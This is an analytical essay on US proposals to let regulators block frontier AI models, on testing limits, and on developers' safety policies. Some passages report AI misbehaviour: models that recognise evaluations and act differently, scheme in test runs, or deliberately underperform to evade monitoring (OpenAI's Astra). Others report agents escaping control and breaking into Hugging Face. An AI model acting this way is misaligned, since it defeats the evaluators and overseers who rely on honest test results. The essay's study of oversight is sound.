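Under the bill's second test, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers every frontier developer, including a company's development and internal use of a model. "Imminent" may be a weaker limit than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. A model could arguably present such a risk today even if nobody expected an attack for months, though a court might read the definition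 more strictly.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. A developer that violated an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day.

An order would have to describe the danger, any corrective action that could remove it, and the conditions for lifting the restriction. The Secretary could limit the order to particular users, uses or safeguards. In the Fable 5 dispute, officials could have restricted the model's cybersecurity work until Anthropic fixed the bypass, without affecting everyone else's access.

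No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to use export controls as a substitute, although the government might still try by citing foreign access.

The bill is less clear about help that people can already get elsewhere. It excludes risks from information that is available in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. Under this clause, Anthropic could not have defended Fable 5 by showing that Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. But the part about weapons covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that this excludes any help the public can get from a rival model. Congress would need to clarify whether help from rival models counts as already available.

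### Reactions and a revision

In *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions from Lori Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". He still wanted some flaws fixed. AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, objected that the bill could override state laws before their federal replacements were ready. The July text barred states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of all three state laws.

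Trahan's later revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. It still sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by December 4, so Trahan may have lost her Republican partner over the change, at least for now.

### Licences, government testers and a duty of care

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model, with independent organisations doing the testing. The July FRONTIER text instead lets a developer release its model unless the Secretary intervenes. A slow regulator would therefore keep harmless models off the market under MONITOR and let dangerous ones be released under FRONTIER.

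Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. A model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable if their models harmed outsiders through actions nobody intended, which would cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

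*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, quotes Jacobs, a sponsor, calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. It also describes a targeted emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other rules would take effect 18 months after passage.

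Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. It would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan wrote in mid-September that companies could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model, and that the bill would override state laws. The negotiators had not published a text or agreed on how much power the government should have. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who considered it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. It was not among the three bills that Hashim and colleagues called serious in December.

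A coalition of advocacy groups tried to influence these talks with a letter of September 16, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards instead of leaving this to companies. It also asked for mandatory independent audits and federal rules that would let states set stricter ones. The SAFE AI Act draft meets most of these demands. The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the first, because it has no binding standards.

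A much more restrictive proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for developers who break the rules, according to TechSpot.

### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's own blueprint, published in June, would make companies submit their models to CAISI for evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block a model. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with submissions. If the agency could evaluate 20 models a year and companies submitted 30, ten would be released without a finished evaluation, whereas under a licensing law like MONITOR those ten would have to wait.

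An evaluation can matter even if officials can't veto a release. They would know what a model could do before the public got it, and a company that ignored a bad result might have trouble defending itself in court. OpenAI's blueprint supports liability for severe harms and rejects a blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules. But Khan points out that the blueprint states this only as a principle and never defines "severe risk", the term on which the evaluations and the liability depend.

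OpenAI wants Congress to copy the main state requirements into federal law and then override the state laws. She also warns that Congress could override them immediately, while CAISI might need years to develop the tests. In between, the state laws would be gone and the federal system would not yet work.

### Anthropic's framework and its October bill

Anthropic's June framework goes further, because it would let the government act on a finding of significant catastrophic risk. Under one option in the framework, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", that finding would have to come from the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluator, not from the agency itself. If both considered a model safe but the agency's scientists disagreed, the agency could not block the model on that ground.

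This protects companies from arbitrary decisions but gives evaluators a lot of influence. Anthropic acknowledges that developers might look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

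TechSpot joked that a model causing $999 million in damage and killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem". The joke applies just as well to California's law and the FRONTIER Act, which use the same figures. Other laws still cover smaller harms. The stronger objections concern how the draft would work, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collects several:

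- Evaluators could certify themselves. Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.
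- States could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would make it harder to get a court to block a model than it is now.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Calvin's point about the judge is fair but somewhat overstated. The department would have to show that the model posed a catastrophic risk, so the judge would hear about the danger. The draft is still lopsided, because it lists the downsides of blocking a model as something to weigh, but not the downsides of allowing it.

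The lack of standards for evaluators is harder to defend. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework. The bill does use court enforcement, which was one of the framework's options. But the framework also recommended publishing standards for evaluators and exploring licences for them. It opposed overriding state laws unless the federal system was at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic had proposed.

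The government suspended Fable 5 without publishing a standard, so Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved. A court would have made officials explain their evidence. Hashim accepts that the company is protecting itself from a capricious government, but argues that it has put its business interests ahead of safety. He also considers the draft's provisions on company security, models escaping containment and automated AI research better than FRONTIER's.

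After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Cimino thereby conceded part of Calvin's objection but did not resolve the evaluator problem.

### One jailbreak under seven rules

A hypothetical case shows how much these differences matter. A very large developer has released a model, and its outside evaluator finds a jailbreak that lets novices shut down hospital networks. An attack could kill more than 50 people, but nobody has attempted one. The developer leaves the model running for the three weeks it needs to develop a fix.

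| Rule | Who could stop the model during those three weeks |
|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | Nobody under this law, though the state could seek a fine if the company broke its own framework |
| EU AI Act and Code | The company, if the risk exceeds its own criteria, or the European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Commerce Secretary, after a referral from the evaluator |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary, with an emergency order |
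| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody, though the company might be liable after an attack |
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency or court, if the evaluator reports a significant risk |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department proves its case |

The answers also depend on whether the authorities learn about the jailbreak. Under the July FRONTIER text, an untested jailbreak is not a "critical safety incident", because nobody has stolen the weights, suffered harm or lost control of the model. The evaluator would have to refer an imminent danger, and large developers would separately have to report catastrophic risks from their models. But a developer that sincerely thought the jailbreak was minor might not report it. If another company found the flaw, as Amazon did with Fable 5, officials would depend on that company to tell them.

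## Can anyone prove that a model is on the safe side of the line?

Any rule that can stop a model's release depends on someone showing that the model is either too dangerous or safe enough. Testers can prove that a model's safeguards are breakable with one successful attack, but proving that the safeguards will hold is much harder because testers can try only a small fraction of what users might do.

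### What a clean test result shows

Suppose testers send a model n malicious requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. The last column of the table below assumes a model receives 100 malicious requests a day.

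| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Malicious requests that could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About one every 3 days |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About one a month |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | About one every 9 years |

So 1,000 trials without a failure support only the claim that the model fails less than 0.3% of the time. One failure in those 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.5%.

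The formula also requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* explains. Attackers violate both conditions because they learn from each refusal and reuse whatever works. Suppose a model's safeguards fail only when a request contains an odd phrase, which appears in 1 in 100,000 of the testers' requests. A test of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of missing the flaw. Once someone posts the phrase online, nearly every attacker who sees it can succeed.

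Testers can do better by counting attackers instead of requests. If 40 specialists work separately and all fail, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of similar specialists would succeed. But this estimate doesn't apply to more skilled attackers. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) similarly notes that when experts pose as attackers, the results depend on the testers' expertise and creativity, which may not match those of real attackers.

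### Models that recognise tests

A test is also misleading if the model behaves differently in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three leading US companies did better than its predecessors.

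The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, it took more covert actions. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment on open-weight models in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on their answers.

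*SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, gives evidence for both views. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% when it didn't. Yet the researchers found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one case, a model reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, then decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

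Regulators can't solve this just by reading a model's written reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs that a model recognised it was being tested in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The model often recognised a test without mentioning it in writing.

Running more of the same tests doesn't help either. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes against its instructions in 5% of test runs, and the limit is 10%. If being in a test lowers that rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, so the model passes a test it should fail. To detect the gap, testers have to give the model the same task in a setting that looks like a test and in one that looks like ordinary use. They can't do this for some dangers, such as an elaborate staged escape, because no ordinary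 version exists.

### What testers find late or cannot measure

Some weaknesses appear only after release, as with Amazon's bypass of Fable 5. Some abilities also appear only then, for example when customers connect a model to new tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions no longer holds.

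Khan points out that there is no accepted measure for two other dangers, loss of control and AI systems that build better AI systems, although OpenAI's blueprint would make companies evaluate both. The blueprint asks CAISI to develop the missing measures with the companies. The companies have expertise that the government needs, but they would also be helping to decide what counts as dangerous.

The government's evaluator, CAISI, is weak too. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This raises doubts about whether they could judge a politically favoured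 company impartially.

Private evaluators can't yet prove that a model is on the safe side of the line. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. That overlooks government testers such as UK AISI, but even they depend on the companies' cooperation. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence that an audit can provide. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

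Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks the main constraint at that budget would be hiring experts rather than buying computing power, because AI companies can pay experts more.

### Arguing that a model is safe enough

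A developer can also make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British law requires one from operators of offshore oil platforms. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The main claim might be that a model raises the yearly chance of a successful attack on a hospital network by less than 1 in 10,000.

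| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Few attackers can get past the safeguards | 40 specialists failed after 50 hours each | A new jailbreak technique |
| The company quickly stops those who do | Monitors caught staged attacks within 20 attempts | Attackers who spread their requests over many accounts |
| Any remaining help adds little | The model did no better than existing tools in simulated attacks | A customer connects the model to stronger tools |

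A safety case lets a regulator examine dangers that no single score captures, and it forces the developer to explain why a test result should hold outside the test. The last column indicates when to reopen the decision. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that a test can firmly establish that a model is able to do something, but is weaker evidence of how often it will do so in real use. Tests are least reliable for behaviour that a model might hide, such as deception. A strong safety case would therefore include protections that work even if the model is deceptive.

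The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes the argument and has every reason to look for evidence that supports it. In 2006 a Nimrod aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was safe. A pass mark is harder for a developer to argue around and easier to apply equally to two companies. A regulator could require a pass mark wherever a good test exists and a safety case for everything else.

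### Rules or standards

Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit, from a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow explained that the two differ in timing. Officials decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency works out much of what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less to follow and apply. Writing a rule is therefore worthwhile for behaviour that occurs often in similar forms, while a standard suits rare or varied behaviour.

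Suppose a detailed release rule costs $20 million to write and $100,000 to apply to each model. An "unreasonable risk" standard costs $2 million to write and $1 million to apply, because experts and lawyers have to argue over every case. After 20 models, each has cost $22 million, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. If regulators judge 30 models a year and the rule stays useful for two years, the rule is the better choice. If it becomes outdated after six months, they will have used it only 15 times, and the standard would have cost less.

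AI's rapid progress therefore favours standards on cost, but Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to obey a law when they can easily learn what it requires. A developer that has to guess what "unreasonable risk" means may withhold a safe model or release a dangerous one. A published number removes the guesswork, but a company can train its model to pass a known test without making it any safer.

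A law could combine the two by prohibiting unreasonable risk and having an agency publish tests, with expiry dates, that developers can use to show compliance. Updating the tests would take time, though, because US agencies generally have to invite public comment and give reasons before changing a binding rule. Khan cites a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled which incidents count.

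CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it. An unpublished test like this offers none of the predictability of a rule.

### Is any line arbitrary?

When danger increases gradually, the exact position of a legal line is usually arbitrary, and this is one objection to separating safe models from unsafe ones. Drink-driving law has the same problem. A driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.081% is hardly more dangerous than one at 0.079%, but in most US states only the first is over the legal limit. Legislators accept this because a clear line is easier to obey and enforce, and because they have good evidence that the risk is too high around that level.

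The same defence works for AI if officials can explain why they chose a particular range. Mistakes near the line also matter less, since a model just above a risk limit is almost as safe as one just below it. But the legal consequences can still differ enormously if one company can sell its model and the other can't. Intermediate measures, such as a release limited to approved users, would reduce that difference.

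Another objection is that a phrase like "unreasonable risk" is too vague to be lawful. Under the US Constitution, courts can strike down a law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it prohibits or that invites arbitrary enforcement. They generally tolerate more vagueness in business regulations with civil penalties than in criminal laws.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that made judges estimate the risk of an imagined "ordinary case" of a crime. But the majority did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. By that reasoning, a release test would be easier to defend if officials had to judge a particular model by its actual safeguards and test results, instead of imagining how a typical model might be misused. Law routinely draws such lines, which answers the claim that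 they are unlawful, but legislators still need evidence that they have put the line in a sensible place.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, the developer must show that its model is safe. Under Anthropic's October draft, the government must show that a model is dangerous. Under one option in Anthropic's June framework, the government can act on a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator.

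Suppose regulators consider 100 models, of which 90 are acceptable and 10 are too dangerous. Testing gives these results:

| True state of the model | Looks safe | Unclear | Looks dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 60 | 28 | 2 |
| Too dangerous | 1 | 4 | 5 |

If the evaluator objects to half of the unclear models, the three arrangements produce different errors:

| Burden of proof | Acceptable models blocked | Dangerous models released |
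|---|---|---|
| Developer proves safety | 30 | 1 |
| Government proves danger | 2 | 5 |
| Evaluator's finding triggers action | 16 | 3 |

Moving the burden of proof from the government to the developer stops 4 more dangerous models but also blocks 28 more acceptable ones. The change is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than seven times as much harm as blocking an acceptable one (28 ÷ 4), which is more likely when the danger is a pandemic than when it is fraud.

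The results are least predictable with an evaluator. One that wants repeat business might approve every unclear model, which would produce the same errors as requiring the government to prove danger. A very cautious evaluator would produce the same errors as requiring the developer to prove safety.

Another reason to put the burden on developers is that they hold most of the evidence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company answered subpoenas about its AI agents with little more than public information and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has engaged "constructively" with the state. Withholding information can help a developer win if the government has to prove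 danger, but it hurts the developer's case if the developer has to prove safety.

Kasirzadeh would put the burden of proof on developers for models at the higher levels of danger, as long as scientists disagree about whether those models are safe. The burden could also shift after release. A developer might have to prove that a model with a major new ability is safe before releasing it, while the government might have to prove danger before withdrawing a model that hospitals and businesses already use.

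### Preventing abuse without losing time

A power to block models could be abused. Officials might punish a company for its politics, protect a favoured rival or simply overreact. The Fable 5 order had no published standard, required no court's approval and set no deadline for a decision. The obvious protections each have a cost:

| Protection | What it prevents | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
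| A court has to approve the block | Action without good evidence | A dangerous model stays in use during the case |
| The law lists the permitted grounds | Blocking a model for unrelated reasons | Officials can't act on a danger that isn't listed |
| Similar models get equal treatment | Favouring one company over another | Officials need time to compare models |
| The agency has a deadline | Leaving a developer waiting indefinitely | An overloaded agency may miss a danger |

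Anthropic's June framework would reduce the delay from going to court by letting the government restrict a model at once in an emergency. The restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Suppose attackers have a 0.1% chance each day of using a flaw to cause a catastrophe. Waiting 60 days for a judgment carries a risk of almost 6%, while acting after two days carries about 0.2%. Delay is less dangerous before release, because the model can stay off the market until the judge decides. But the delay then hurts the developer, so it needs a fast hearing.

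The framework would also hold all equally capable covered models to the same standards and bar officials from favouring a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' abilities or test results. This protection matters more if the government's testers answer informally to the White House. It need not cause much delay if officials can act against the most urgent danger first and then examine comparable models.

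The law needs a sensible default for when an evaluation is late. Under OpenAI's blueprint, permission is then automatic. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, which would give the agency more time without letting it delay indefinitely.

### Making companies pay afterwards

Liability can partly replace approval before release. If companies have to pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to prevent it, and no agency has to judge every model in advance. California is testing this approach under existing laws. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face.

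The state alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state is suing under California's ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and for public nuisance, which means interference with rights that the public shares. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, Florida's suit over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users adds claims of negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.

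California's investigation has revealed information that voluntary disclosure did not. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair objection to unequal treatment, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate.

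The state wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, and any profits from the alleged violations. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000, but a different method of counting could produce a much larger sum. The court orders may matter more because they could prevent future incidents, but they would come only after the attack and bind only OpenAI.

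A court could deal with the Hugging Face attack because the harm was limited. The attackers reached five customer datasets, and the company survived to investigate. Liability works much less well for catastrophes, because compensation can't undo deaths or the release of a virus. If criminals carried out the attack, victims would also have to prove that the model made a difference and that the developer should be responsible for how the criminals used it.

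A company also can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion could spend $300 million on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard would prevent $1 billion in expected damage, so the public would want the company to buy it. But the company can lose at most $200 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $200 million in expected payments, less than the safeguard costs. Compulsory insurance could reduce this gap, but only up to the amount insurers are willing to cover.

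## How do developers justify their own releases, and are their claims consistent?

US law still leaves most release decisions to the company that built the model. Leading developers have published policies for making those decisions. Most of these policies describe dangerous abilities, the safeguards a model needs once it has them, and who in the company approves a release. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so violating one can now have legal consequences.

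### The companies' own tiers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older.

| Company | What triggers stronger safeguards | What counts as enough | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, replace the rare experts who could design new ones, sabotage important work, or automate AI research | A "strong argument" that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
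| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and automated AI research, plus lower "tracked" levels for some dangers | Remaining risk at "an acceptable level" | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

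None of the three sets a numerical limit on the remaining risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective judgement and says safeguards should balance safety with innovation.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model with High ability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical ability also needs them during development. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company thought a document written mostly in 2023 no longer suited its systems. The High and Critical levels still appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November.

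Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do, and the "strong argument" standard is in the second category. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for the less advanced weapons threshold, for example, but doesn't guarantee it. For that threshold, it plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, along with access controls, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the weights.

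Other companies use different methods. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluator METR, quotes the policies of twelve developers as they stood in December 2025. Microsoft rated abilities low, medium, high or critical. Meta reserved its critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, and promised to stop development if it couldn't reduce the risk. xAI relied more on benchmark scores.

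Outsiders have little power under any of the three main policies. Anthropic promises to commission an outside review about once a year, but this review mainly checks whether the company followed its own procedures. Anthropic must have outsiders review a risk report in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The second is when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for a review. Google involves outsiders where it considers this "required or appropriate".

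### Four arguments for releasing a model

Developers most often argue that **safeguards have reduced the risk enough**. OpenAI used this argument for GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It paused some training, added monitoring and tightened security. On September 1 it confirmed the rating and judged the safeguards sufficient, and it released the model two days later.

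OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) supports the decision to release Astra partly by comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is evidence of progress, but it doesn't show that Astra is safe enough, because a model that misbehaves half as often can still be more dangerous if each failure could do more than twice as much damage. OpenAI also reported a weakness that counts against release. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught.

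The argument also depends on the company judging a model's abilities correctly. According to Constantin, OpenAI underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, so it was not running its new monitoring on that model. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing used in training.

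A second defence is that **similar capability is already available**. Google makes this part of its release test. If another company's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. But when Google assesses whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, it compares the model with a world without generative AI. That baseline is fixed, while the one it uses to judge whether the safeguards are good enough changes as other companies release models.

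Companies also argue that **defenders need access**. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as having High cyber ability, it offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence (Fortune, 2026). In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues that advanced cyber abilities are unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long, so defenders should get them early.

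This argument is stronger for software than for biology. A company that finds a flaw in its program can often repair it in days, while a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. In its policy, Google cites the potential for automated cyber defence as a reason not to require the strictest protection for the weights of models with dangerous cyber abilities, but warns that defences against some biological and chemical threats are difficult to build.

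The fourth argument is that **staged release limits harm**. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public because it could find software flaws. This limited how many people could misuse the model and gave defenders time to repair their systems. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public behind classifiers.

The head start helps only with the flaws that defenders can repair before it ends. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on Glasswing, Anthropic's project for finding and repairing software flaws with AI. A critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the project's public ledger, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the people who maintain the software. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the total. The remaining flaws were not necessarily easy to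 exploit, but at that rate a two-month delay would have been too short to repair most of them.

These arguments can conflict when a company applies them to the same model. Limiting the first users does little to protect the public if attackers can already get equal help elsewhere. A company can reasonably use one argument in April and the other a year later, but it should explain what changed.

### Does the same ability get the same tier?

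The companies set fairly similar thresholds for biological weapons. Suppose a model could help someone with a science degree make a known biological weapon, and a rival's model already offers the same help.

| Company | Likely result | Comparison used |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level, if the expected harm is severe | A world without generative AI |
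| Anthropic | First weapons threshold, if the weapon could cause catastrophic damage | None stated |
| Microsoft | High | None stated in the definition of the level |
| Meta | Perhaps below critical | Whether the model "uniquely" enables the attack |

Four of the five would probably require stronger safeguards, whatever the rival had done. Meta's wording leaves more room to treat the model as less dangerous because the rival released first. The level names are also misleading, because "Critical" is the level above High at OpenAI and Microsoft, while Google's critical level for biology covers roughly what OpenAI calls High.

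The policies differ much more on cyberattacks. OpenAI has two levels for them and Google has one. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, even though the company restricted Mythos Preview because of that danger. Anthropic still uses strong classifiers to protect Fable 5 against cyber misuse, but outside its published tiers.

Anthropic describes the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled experts. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. These descriptions overlap, but the companies have not published shared test results showing whether their models belong in the same tier. A law that relied on companies' own tiers could therefore impose different duties on developers of equally dangerous models.

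### Do companies follow their own policies?

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, has collected several disputed cases. Gallagher describes one in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher responds that dishonesty could be more dangerous in a coding model, since such models often act on their own.

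Google promises a new evaluation when an update brings meaningful new abilities. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google first pointed to those for Gemini 3 Pro, then said it had done additional tests. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. If so, the public had used a new frontier model for a week before Google published an assessment of it.

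The most serious allegation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treated it as the company's first model with High cyber ability, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it met the threshold. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's safety framework, this rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released the model without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that breaking the framework could violate S.B. 53 and lead to millions of dollars in fines.

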